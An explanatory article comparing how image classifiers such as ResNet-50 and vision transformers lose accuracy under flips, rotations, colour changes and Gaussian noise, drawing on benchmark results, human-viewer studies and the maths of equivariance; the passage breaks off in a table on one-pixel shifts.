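# Why image models tolerate small rotations, flips and mild colour changes better than noise and strong colour distortion

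## What do these transformations do to an image, and how is the damage measured?

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows, such as "tabby cat" or "obelisk". Many of the best-studied classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers test them on 50,000 other photographs not used in training. Mirroring the test photographs or tilting them a few degrees lowers a standard ImageNet classifier's accuracy by about a percentage point or less, and a mild colour change also does little harm. Strong random noise or severe colour distortion lowers its accuracy by tens of points.

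### Three families of transformation

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Classifiers commonly work on a small 224 × 224-pixel version of the picture, which contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Every transformation discussed below alters those numbers.

*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 56 papers and sorts the alterations found in them into ten categories. Three are relevant here. Geometric transformations move pixels to new positions, photometric transformations change pixel values without changing the layout, and noise injection adds random disturbances.

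A horizontal flip is the simplest geometric case. The first column of pixels trades places with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on; all 150,528 numbers survive, in a different order. The same holds for a quarter turn of a square image. A five-degree tilt is messier. If u and v are a pixel's coordinates measured from the centre, rotation by an angle θ sends it to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ, v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ.

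A five-degree rotation moves a pixel in the middle of the right-hand edge, 112 pixels from the centre, by about ten pixels. Most pixels land between grid points, so the software blends neighbouring values (interpolation), which softens fine detail a little. The rotation also leaves the corners of the frame empty, and Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, filled them with black. They also point out that a small rotation can look almost the same to a human viewer but be a large change when the differences are added up pixel by pixel.

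Colour changes and noise both leave pixels where they are, but they differ in how many independent numbers determine the change. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf, 2018) defines a brightness change to an image I as I + 255v, with one number v for the entire picture. It defines Gaussian noise as I(x, y) + 255z at each position (x, y), where z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation sigma. In the usual form of the test, the computer draws a new z for each of the 150,528 values. A sigma of 0.1 therefore typically shifts a value by about 25 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, with some values going up and others down. The software clips any result outside the scale.

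Four neighbouring values from one colour channel show the difference. The noisy row below uses made-up noise values of +31, −12, +8 and −40.

| Alteration | Values | Steps between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 200, 230 | +10, +180, +30 |
| Horizontal flip | 230, 200, 20, 10 | −30, −180, −10 |
| Brightness raised by 20 | 30, 40, 220, 250 | +10, +180, +30 |
| Inversion (255 minus the value) | 245, 235, 55, 25 | −10, −180, −30 |
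| Gaussian noise, sigma 0.1 | 41, 8, 208, 190 | −33, +200, −18 |

Brightening leaves every step unchanged. The noise barely changes the large step, which might be the edge of an object, but it reverses both small ones, which might be fur or grass. Someone who knows that the picture was flipped, brightened or inverted can also undo the change exactly, as long as no pixel value was clipped at either end of the scale. To remove the noise exactly, they would need to know the random value added to each pixel.

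### What counts as a strong colour distortion

Papers use colour terms inconsistently. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) uses "color distortion" for a routine part of training that randomly shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and occasionally converts images to grey. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) groups photographic negatives with shifted colours and uses the term "color noise". In work on tissue slides, *Inter-Semantic Domain Adversarial in Histopathological Images* (2022) uses "color shift" to mean matching the average and spread of an image's colours to those of a reference image. Definitions of "brightness" also differ. Bunne and colleagues add a constant to change brightness and multiply by a constant to change contrast, while *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026)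 calls the multiplication brightness.

The names are therefore a poor guide, and it is safer to classify the transformations by what they do to the pixels. Here, a global colour change applies one rule to the colour of every pixel, such as a moderate shift in brightness, saturation or hue. A strong colour distortion reverses or scrambles the relations between light and dark or between colours. Examples are inversion, solarisation (inverting only the pixels brighter than some threshold) and colour noise drawn separately for each pixel.

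Inversion swaps light and dark, so it belongs with the strong distortions, although De Silva and colleagues group it with brightness and contrast because it also applies a single rule to the whole image. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, similarly separates mild photometric adjustments, which resemble the ordinary variation between cameras and lighting conditions, from "strong photometric distortion", which makes a picture look unlike a natural photograph. The difference is one of degree, and no source gives a threshold.

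Hue shifts show that there is no sharp line between the two kinds. Software often converts each pixel's three channel numbers into hue (a position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and value (the largest of the three numbers). A hue shift moves every pixel by the same angle around the wheel. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) applies the same shift to all pixels because changing hue and saturation at random, pixel by pixel, would have produced visible noise. It also holds value fixed to preserve the structure of the object. But colours with the same value can differ in perceived lightness: pure yellow and pure blue both have the maximum value, and blue looks much darker. A half turn of the wheel exchanges the two, so a large hue shift can change the pattern of light and dark even when value is fixed.

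### Networks, cues and invariance

Two designs dominate image classification. A convolutional network (CNN) uses filters, which are small grids of weights, such as three pixels by three. The network places a filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products, and repeats this at every position. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right gives a high output wherever the image changes from dark to light from left to right. Later layers apply filters to these outputs, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image, for example, yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The ViT then relates every patch to every other through attention, a learned weighting of how much each patch's description draws on the others, and keeps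 a code for each patch's position.

Training sets the weights of both designs from labelled examples. Engineers usually extend the set of examples with data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images while keeping their labels. Random crops and mirror images are standard for ImageNet.

An image contains shape, texture and colour cues that can help a model identify an object. A cat's shape includes its outline and the arrangement of parts such as its ears and legs, while its texture is the fine, repeated pattern of its fur. Experimenters separate these cues by removing some of them. Greyscale conversion removes only the colour, as *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes, whereas edge drawings and silhouettes also remove the texture and leave the shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses a benchmark that includes silhouettes, edge maps, noise, colour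 changes and rotation, along with results from human viewers. Researchers still dispute how much of the damage from noise occurs because models rely on texture.

Two further words describe what a network, or a part of one, does when its input changes. Write x for the image, T for the transformation and f for the network or the part. The part is invariant to T if its output stays the same, and equivariant if its output undergoes the same transformation as the input:

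invariance: f(Tx) = f(x)

equivariance: f(Tx) = T f(x)

The second formula is, strictly, a special case of equivariance. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) calls it "same-equivariance", because in general the output may change in a regular way that differs from the change in the input. For instance, rotating an image might shift the output. A classifier's final output should be invariant, since tilting a cat doesn't change the correct label. Equivariance is more natural in the early layers. If the cat moves ten pixels to the right, the map of filter outputs does too, apart from small errors that arise when a network keeps only some of the positions.

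*SO(2) and O(2) Equivariance in Image Recognition with Bessel-Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that convolution guarantees this for shifts but generally not for rotations. Convolution doesn't guarantee it for mirroring either, because the dark-to-light filter described above gives the opposite sign when the edge faces the other way. A CNN's tolerance of flips and small tilts therefore cannot come from sliding its filters alone.

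### Measuring the damage

The usual measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the unaltered images minus accuracy on the altered ones, in percentage points. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) reports the drop in top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice is the correct label. Relative accuracy is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the same images unaltered.

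The number of percentage points lost and the share of accuracy kept can rank models differently, because a weak classifier has fewer points to lose. If noise lowers one classifier's accuracy from 80% to 60% and another's from 50% to 35%, the first loses more points (20 versus 15) but keeps a larger share of its original accuracy (75% versus 70%).

A small drop in accuracy also doesn't prove invariance, because newly correct labels can offset newly wrong ones. Suppose a classifier labels 760 of 1,000 photographs correctly. After mirroring, it might get 30 of those wrong and 28 of the others right. Accuracy then drops by 0.2 percentage points, although at least 58 labels have changed. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) therefore measures separately how often the label on an altered image is correct and how often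 it matches the label the classifier gave before the alteration.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise and brightness, at five severities each. They chose the severity settings separately for each type, so level 3 noise and level 3 brightness are not matched on any common scale. Because some types were harder than others, their headline score divides each classifier's total error on a corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older CNN, on the same corruption. This helps compare classifiers but not corruptions, because AlexNet scores 100 on every type by definition. Comparing noise with brightness requires the raw accuracies, and the result holds only for the strengths tested.

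### Average case and worst case

All of these measures capture the average effect of alterations chosen without regard to the classifier. Other research looks for the alteration to each image that most harms classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the average case as the expected accuracy over a set of corruptions, and the worst case as the lowest accuracy that a small perturbation tailored to the classifier can cause.

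Average and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. Engstrom and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, which labelled 75.96% of unrotated ImageNet photographs correctly. When they rotated each photograph by a random angle of up to 30 degrees either way, accuracy fell to 67.90%. When they tried 31 angles in the same range and counted a photograph as correct only if the label was right at every angle, accuracy was 44.98%. A classifier that mislabelled each photograph at exactly one of the 31 angles would have an average accuracy of about 97% and a worst-case accuracy of zero.

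The measured damage from colour shifts also depends on how many are tried on each image. Hosseini and Poovendran tested a CNN that was 93.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. A single random hue shift fooled the network on just over 14% of images. Trying up to 1,000 combined shifts of hue and saturation per image cut its accuracy to 5.7%. Comparing that last figure with an average result for noise would make colour shifts seem far more damaging than noise.

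Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, describes classifiers as relatively robust to random noise, but the comparison is with worst-case perturbations. A worst-case perturbation is entirely in the direction that changes the label soonest, whereas random noise spreads over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph and pushes only slightly in that direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) finds that random noise typically has to be larger than a worst-case perturbation by a factor of about the square root of the number of input values to change the label, which is roughly 390 for a photograph of this size. This is compatible with benchmark results, because the noise used in benchmarks is strong enough that it can still lower a classifier's accuracy by tens of percentage points.

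## How large is the difference in standard image classifiers?

Maheshwari tested four ready-made ImageNet classifiers on the 50,000 test photographs, altering the photographs in one way at a time and measuring each classifier's accuracy. Two of the classifiers were CNNs, ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152, and two were vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16. All four scored between 76.1% and 78.3% on unaltered photographs, so the accuracy drops below are easy to compare across models.

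| Alteration | ResNet-50: drop in points | ViT-B/16: drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right flip | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rotation, 5° | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rotation, 10° | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Rotation, 25° | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Rotation, 45° | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Rotation, 90° | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| Up-down flip | 24.6 | 29.6 |
| Gaussian noise, sigma 0.05 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Gaussian noise, sigma 0.1 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Gaussian noise, sigma 0.2 | 23.2 | 13.6 |
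| Gaussian noise, sigma 0.3 | 40.6 | 23.4 |
| Gaussian noise, sigma 0.4 | 54.2 | 34.0 |
| Gaussian noise, sigma 0.5 | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| Gaussian noise, sigma 1.0 | 74.7 | 70.9 |

The table shows rotations in one direction only; rotating the photographs the other way gave accuracy drops within half a point of these. Mirroring reduced ResNet-50's correct labels by a net 111 out of 50,000, while noise at sigma 0.1 reduced them by 3,949. With mirroring, ResNet-152 labelled 27 fewer images correctly and ViT-L/16 labelled seven more. For all four models, a five-degree tilt lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points and a ten-degree tilt by 1.2 to 2.2.

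Small tilts do less harm than noise, but Maheshwari argues from these figures that even simple alterations do real harm. If a ten-degree tilt changes accuracy by more than a point, the paper argues, researchers should be slower to celebrate a new model that beats an old one by a point or two.

Maheshwari's text describes the noise settings as standard deviations, but the tables label the same numbers "variance". The text is almost certainly right. If the strongest setting, 255, were a variance, the standard deviation would be only 16 brightness steps, and noise that faint could hardly reduce ResNet-50's accuracy to 1.4%. The text also describes the standard deviation as "varying between 0 and" each setting, which could mean that the software drew a new strength for every photograph, up to that limit. The results rule this out, because a tenth of the photographs in the strongest test would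 then have had a standard deviation below 0.1. ResNet-50 labelled 68.2% of photographs correctly when the setting was 0.1, so that tenth alone should have given it an accuracy of 6.8% in the strongest test, rather than 1.4%.

### Where noise overtakes rotation

Rotation is measured in degrees and noise in sigma, so the two curves have no meaningful crossing point. But interpolating linearly between Maheshwari's settings gives a rough estimate of how far a photograph must be rotated to reduce accuracy as much as a given amount of noise does.

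| Noise | Equally costly rotation, ResNet-50 | Equally costly rotation, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma 0.05 | 14° | 7° |
| Sigma 0.1 | 28° | 17° |
| Sigma 0.2 | 77° | 38° |
| Sigma 0.3 | None tested | 68° |

The figures for rotations above 45 degrees are the least certain, since Maheshwari tested no angle between 45 and 90. Noise lowers accuracy more than a 90-degree rotation does once sigma exceeds about 0.22 for ResNet-50 and about 0.36 for ViT-B/16.

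Rotation probably does little more damage than this at any angle. A half turn is an up-down flip followed by a left-right flip, and the left-right flip barely affects accuracy, so a half turn should lower ResNet-50's accuracy about as much as an up-down flip does, by about 25 points. Noise can do much more damage, and at sigma 1.0 ResNet-50 loses almost all of its accuracy.

Weak noise can do less harm than a small rotation. At sigma 0.05, ViT-B/16 loses 1.2 points, less than it loses to a ten-degree rotation, and ViT-L/16 loses 0.7 points, compared with 1.3 for the rotation. For these two transformers, noise becomes more harmful than the rotation somewhere between sigma 0.05 and 0.1.

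The transformers lost less accuracy to noise than the CNNs at every setting. At sigma 0.3, the drops were 41 points for ResNet-50, 31 for ResNet-152, 23 for ViT-B/16 and 19 for ViT-L/16. The transformers had no such advantage on rotation, where ViT-B/16 did slightly worse than ResNet-50 at every angle.

The ViTs' advantage may come from their training data rather than the transformer design. Maheshwari took the two ViTs from a public collection of trained models. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, used ViTs from the same collection and report that these were trained on 14 million images before their final training on ImageNet. The standard ResNets were trained on little more than a million. In a regression by Geirhos and colleagues on the accuracy of 52 models on distorted images, the size of the training set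 had a clear effect (p < 0.00001). The choice of transformer or CNN had no clear effect by itself (p = 0.86), although it interacted with the size of the training set.

Maheshwari also tested shifts and changes of scale, and found that moving pixels around is not always harmless. ResNet-50 lost 0.7 points when the picture was shifted sideways by a tenth of its width, and 0.6 when it was shrunk to nine tenths of its size. At half size, the loss was 17 points. At a fifth of its size, where the photograph fills a patch about 45 pixels wide, ResNet-50 lost 71 points, nearly as much as under the strongest noise.

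All these figures are averages over 1,000 classes, and tolerance varies between classes. Bunne and colleagues increased each transformation step by step for AlexNet and a ResNet, one class at a time. Both networks kept predicting the same label up to a threshold that depended on the class as well as the transformation.

### The older corruption benchmarks

ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark described earlier, provides older evidence of the same gap. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted photographs as a fixed set so that everyone would test on the same images, and asked that nobody train on those corruptions. They intended the severities to range "from negligible to pulverizing".

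Their scores are relative to AlexNet's errors, but they also list AlexNet's average errors, so the raw figures are recoverable. Under Gaussian noise AlexNet mislabelled 88.6% of photographs, averaged over the five severities, and ResNet-50 scored 80, meaning 80% as many errors:

0.80 × 88.6% = 70.9% mislabelled.

ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9% of clean photographs, so the noise lowered its accuracy by 47 percentage points. The drops for other corruptions, calculated the same way, are listed below. They could be off by about a point because the published scores are rounded.

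| Corruption, average of five severities | AlexNet: drop in points | ResNet-50: drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45 | 47 |
| Shot noise (imitates the graininess of light) | 46 | 49 |
| Impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels) | 49 | 53 |
| Contrast | 42 | 37 |
| Elastic warping | 21 | 31 |
| Brightness | 13 | 8 |

Noise reduced accuracy far more than a change in brightness did, both in AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and in the later ResNet-50. ResNet-50 mislabels little more than half as many clean photographs as AlexNet, and it lost less accuracy when brightness changed. But it lost no less when noise was added, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption in itself had "barely changed" between the two.

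The other rows fit this pattern less neatly. A contrast change applies one rule to every pixel, as a brightness change does, yet it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 37 points. Elastic warping, which stretches some small regions of the image and squeezes others, adds no noise but lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 31 points, more than a quarter turn did in Maheshwari's test. Warping bends an object's outlines, whereas rotation keeps the distances between its parts the same. A saturation change, one of Hendrycks and Dietterich's extra corruptions outside the main 15, lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 22 points. These figures are averages that include the harshest settings, and a mild version of each change would lower accuracy less.

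ImageNet-C has no flips or rotations, so it can't be used to compare their effects with those of noise. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the benchmark has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations or shifts.

Hendrycks and Dietterich did include rotations in a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, which tests very small changes. Each test photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. In the shift sequences, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The benchmark ignores whether a label is right and counts how often it changes. Converting the published scores in the same way as before gives these rates for ResNet-50:

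- Gaussian noise: 14.0%
- change of scale: 11.3%
- rotation: 6.8%
- sideways shift: 4.8%
- brightness: 3.0%

The changes rank in the usual order, but Hendrycks and Dietterich measured noise differently from the rest. They compared every noisy frame with the clean photograph, whereas for the other changes they compared each frame with the one before it. The 6.8% is therefore the effect of a single small step of rotation, and comparing the first frame with the last would probably have found more changed labels. Even small rotations changed some labels in ImageNet-P.

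### Is ten degrees comparable with a sigma of 0.1?

All these figures may simply reflect noise that was stronger than the rotation. Checking this requires measuring the strength of both on the same scale.

The usual candidate is pixel distance. Put each of the photograph's 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, subtract the original image x from the altered image x′, square the differences, add them and take the square root:

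d = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

Dividing d by the square root of 150,528, which is about 388, gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, a measure of the typical change per value. For Gaussian noise, the RMS change is sigma, so noise at sigma 0.1 puts the image at a distance of about 0.1 × 388 = 38.8 from the original. A brightness increase of 0.1 changes every value by 0.1, so the distance is also about 38.8, ignoring clipping in both cases.

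A flip needs one more step. Let s be the standard deviation of the pixel values in the photograph, and ρ the correlation between the photograph and its mirror image, which is 1 for a perfectly symmetrical picture and 0 for one whose two halves are unrelated. Mirroring leaves the mean and the standard deviation unchanged, and so

RMS change = √( 2s²(1 − ρ) ).

If s is 0.25 and ρ is 0.3, which are illustrative values rather than measurements, the RMS change from a flip is √(2 × 0.0625 × 0.7), or about 0.30, the same as for noise at sigma 0.3. That amount of noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 41 points, while the flip lowered it by 0.2. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed correlation. With the same s, ρ would have to be 0.98 for the flip to be as small a change as noise at sigma 0.05.

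The same formula gives a rough estimate of the change from a ten-degree rotation, which moves pixels about 15 positions on average and nearly 20 at the middle of an edge. Assuming a correlation of 0.6 between values 15 pixels apart, the RMS change is about 0.22, not counting the empty corners. That is more than double the change from noise at sigma 0.1. The rotation would change pixel values less than the noise only if the correlation were above 0.92. Yet ResNet-50 lost 1.6 points from the rotation and 7.9 from the noise.

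The objection fails on this measure, since the left-right flip and the tilt change the image more than the noise does, yet the noise does more harm. But pixel distance is a poor guide to harm in general. If a photograph correlates at only 0.1 with its upside-down copy, because there is sky at the top and ground at the bottom, an up-down flip has an RMS change of about 0.34, against 0.30 for the left-right flip, yet the accuracy drops differ by a factor of about a hundred. Pixel distance therefore cannot show that a ten-degree tilt and noise with sigma 0.1 are a fair match either.

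Another approach is to compare distortions by how often a classifier is likely to encounter them in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption this way, weighting each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. By that definition, a ten-degree rotation and noise of sigma 0.1 would be comparable if photographs tilted that far were about as common as photographs that noisy. The definition is sensible, but the benchmark does not apply it. Hendrycks and Dietterich do not estimate the frequencies, and the benchmark's score gives the five severities equal weight. Maheshwari's settings are round numbers, so they probably do not reflect measured frequencies either.

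### Human viewers as a second yardstick

Another measure of an alteration's severity is how well people recognise the altered images. If noise makes an object hard for people to recognise, a network's failure is weak evidence of a flaw specific to the network.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people in a vision laboratory with three CNNs. Viewers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask to cut short further processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. The experimenters showed the CNNs the same kinds of images and converted the networks' 1,000 fine-grained classes into the same 16 categories. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

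Four of their twelve image manipulations are relevant here. Greyscale conversion removed the colour. The false-colour version replaced each colour with its opposite but kept each pixel's luminance (its measured lightness). The rotations were 90, 180 and 270 degrees. For the noise test, they first made the image grey and cut its contrast to 30%, then added to each pixel a random number drawn uniformly from the range −w to +w.

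At w = 0.35, that noise had a standard deviation of 0.35/√3, or about 0.20, close to Maheshwari's sigma of 0.2. But it was added to images that had lost 70% of their contrast, so relative to the contrast that remained, it was as strong as noise with a sigma of 0.67 on an ordinary photograph.

People and CNNs did about equally well on greyscale and false-colour images, which preserve luminance, but people did clearly better on noisy images and on images with large rotations. The networks' mistakes under noise were also biased towards particular labels. With strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled images "bottle" almost regardless of what they showed.

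For the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues collected new human data for the same manipulations and added five sets of images, such as sketches and silhouettes. The whole study included 85,120 trials with 90 observers. This time several people, usually four per experiment, saw exactly the same images, which made it possible to compare individual mistakes. The 52 models ranged from AlexNet to networks trained on hundreds of millions of images.

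Geirhos and colleagues excluded every condition in which people averaged less than 20% correct, because comparing classifiers with people is not useful when both are close to guessing. This ruled out the noise levels w = 0.6 and w = 0.9. People stayed at or above 20% at w = 0.35 and at all three rotations, which turned the picture sideways or upside down. Part of the damage from the strongest noise must therefore come from the image itself, since people could not read it either.

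A fair test of the original question would find the amount of noise that lowers people's accuracy as much as a ten-degree tilt does, then compare how much accuracy the networks lose under each. Neither experiment allows this comparison, because both used only quarter and half turns, with no small tilts or mirror images. The experiments may also understate what people can do because they showed each image only briefly, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. They also used broad categories, such as dog and chair, which are easier to tell apart than ImageNet's many breeds of dog.

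The human advantage had shrunk by 2021. On 12 of the 17 image sets, including greyscale, false colour, rotation and noise, the best models were more accurate than the human viewers. Averaged over all 17 sets, ResNet-50 got 55.9% right. A ViT-L trained on 14 million images got 73.3%, and Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million, got 82.9%. The large losses in Maheshwari's tables are therefore not inevitable for image classifiers, although these averages do not show how much of the gain was on noise and how much was on rotation.

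Five of the models were ResNet-50s, most of them trained to resist small worst-case perturbations. The more strongly they were trained this way, the more susceptible they were to random degradation. A 90-degree rotation cut accuracy by 50%.

Even where models matched people in accuracy, they tended to fail on different images. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which corrects for agreement by chance:

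κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A person and a model agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. Two viewers who are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never get the same image wrong, so κ corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had an average κ of 0.17 with the human viewers, lower than the 0.21 of the much less accurate ResNet-50. The more robust models' errors were no more like human errors than the other models' were, whether the images were rotated, greyscale, false-colour or noisy.

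## When do rotations and flips stop being harmless?

A left-right flip lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.2 points, while a quarter turn lowers it by 26, even though both only rearrange a photograph's pixels.

Rotating a photograph can move the object within the frame, change its orientation, blur fine detail through interpolation, and cut off parts of the picture while leaving empty corners. A ten-degree tilt usually does all four. A quarter turn of a square image needs no interpolation and cuts nothing off. It can move an off-centre object, as can a left-right flip, but Maheshwari found that ResNet-50 lost only 0.7 points when the picture was shifted sideways by a tenth of its width. Nearly all of the 26 points lost to a quarter turn must therefore come from the change in orientation.

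At smaller angles, the side effects of rotation matter more. Half-pixel shifts give a rough idea of how much one of these, interpolation, affects predictions. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, with wrap-around shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture return on the other. These shifts lose no content and don't change the orientation. On ImageNet, random whole-pixel shifts changed 8.6% of the model's predicted labels, and half-pixel shifts, which require interpolation, changed 10.2%. Interpolation therefore added only 1.6 percentage points, although the interpolation method used in this test preserves more detail than the usual one.

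Empty corners seem to lower accuracy more. Engstrom and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images by random angles of up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels, which lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 92.6% to 60.8%. When they filled the gaps with a mirrored continuation of the picture instead of black, accuracy was 66.4%, so the black filling accounts for about six of the 32 points lost.

Lost content doesn't explain the rest of the drop in accuracy. In another test, Engstrom and colleagues placed ImageNet photographs on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained a ResNet-50 on these images. Random rotations and shifts then lowered its accuracy by 27 percentage points, compared with 13 for a network trained and tested with ordinary framing.

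### Objects with a usual way up

If orientation is the problem, rotation should reduce accuracy less for objects that look the same from every angle. In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016) tested three CNNs on photographs of 200 North American bird species, cropped to the bird. They had trained the networks first on ImageNet and then on the birds. They also tested one of the networks, AlexNet, on flowers and on cat and dog breeds.

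| Images and network | Unaltered: accuracy, % | Left-right flip | Quarter turn | Upside-down flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, AlexNet | 62.6 | 62.6 | 32.2 | 27.1 |
| Birds, VGG19 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 45.9 | 36.2 |
| Birds, GoogLeNet | 77.8 | 77.5 | 38.3 | 31.7 |
| Cats and dogs, AlexNet | 79.6 | 79.5 | 48.5 | 39.2 |
| Flowers, AlexNet | 87.0 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 75.9 |

A quarter turn lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 30 points on birds but only 9 on flowers, which Rodner and colleagues note are close to rotationally symmetric. Bunne and colleagues found the same pattern in individual ImageNet classes. The network's confidence in the label "orange" was the same at every angle, while for objects with a single axis of symmetry, confidence fell and then recovered at 180 degrees.

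The left-right flips did have an effect. Mirroring changed 14% of AlexNet's labels on the birds, although its accuracy stayed at exactly 62.56%.

Aerial photographs have no usual way up, since a car seen from above can point in any direction. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares them with ordinary scenes, using VMamba, a recent design that reads an image as sequences of patches. The models had to label every pixel, a task called segmentation. They were scored by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, with 100 for a perfect match. When the test images were rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, the smaller VMamba's score fell from 78.4 to 32.7 on street scenes and from 40.2 to 16.0 on a varied set of everyday scenes. On two sets of aerial images, its score fell by 0.9 and 0.1 points.

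The paper also measures how much the typical position of each class, such as sky or road, depends on which way up the images are. This measure ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 for the four sets of ordinary photographs and was at most 0.05 for the aerial and medical sets. The paper treats the link as a correlation, but the link fits the birds and flowers well.

### Why filters do not carry over to rotated images

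Convolution handles shifts for a simple reason. Take a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and apply it to a row with an edge in it:

0, 0, 9, 9, 9 gives 0, 9, 0, 0.

Move the edge one pixel to the right, and the output moves with it:

0, 0, 0, 9, 9 gives 0, 0, 9, 0.

This always works because the filter has the same weights at every position. If every row of the image contains this edge, the edges form a vertical line. A quarter turn makes that line horizontal. Each row is then all zeros or all nines, so the filter outputs zero everywhere.

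In symbols, let w be the filter, x the image, R a quarter turn and ∗ the sliding operation. Then

w ∗ (Rx) = R((R⁻¹w) ∗ x).

Applying the filter w to an image rotated by 90 degrees gives the same result as applying a different filter, R⁻¹w, to the original and then rotating the output. A filter is therefore equivariant to a quarter turn only if it looks the same after one. A trained CNN has filters for edges in many directions, so some other filter will probably respond to the horizontal line. But the next layer's weights are fixed too, and weights that match an upright ear above an eye don't match the same parts lying sideways.

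Engineers can build the missing symmetry into a network. The redesigned network in *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* uses each filter in four orientations. A quarter turn only changes which copy responds, and the network averages over the copies at the end, so its label is the same at all four quarter turns. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the smaller version had a third as many weights as the ordinary VMamba and was 88.6% accurate on upright photographs, against VMamba's 87.8%. An earlier rotation-invariant version of VMamba, which the paper also tests, was stable at quarter turns but lost accuracy sharply at the angles between them.

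Rotation is hard for vision transformers to handle for two reasons. A quarter turn moves each patch to a place with a different position code, and it rearranges the pixels inside the patch. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) identifies the position codes as the reason transformers are hard to make exactly equivariant, but results in *What DINO saw* (2026) suggest that removing the codes would not be enough.

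That paper tests DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer trained without labels. The test transforms a photograph, extracts DINOv2's features (the numbers that describe each patch), moves them back to their original places and uses them for segmentation. If the features were equivariant, the segmentation score would not change. The score was 0.762 mIoU (1 is perfect) without transformation, 0.760 after a wrap-around shift, 0.476 after an upside-down flip and 0.456 after a quarter turn. A version without position codes also fell, from 0.757 to 0.436 after a quarter turn. Without position codes, a transformer treats its patches as an unordered collection, so the loss must come from the rearranged pixels inside each patch.

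Other recent encoders are also sensitive to rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares each encoder's features for an image with its features for a rotated copy. The similarity fell as the angle grew, most steeply for DINOv2, but also for the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL and for CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained to match images with text. Features can change without changing the predicted label, so these similarities can't be used to calculate how much accuracy drops.

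### One-pixel shifts

In practice, CNNs aren't fully equivariant to shifts either. Most of them keep only some positions, such as every second value, to save computation. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the problem with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each pair.

| Step | Original row | Same row, shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
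| Largest value in each pair | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Zhang's version, with blurring | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

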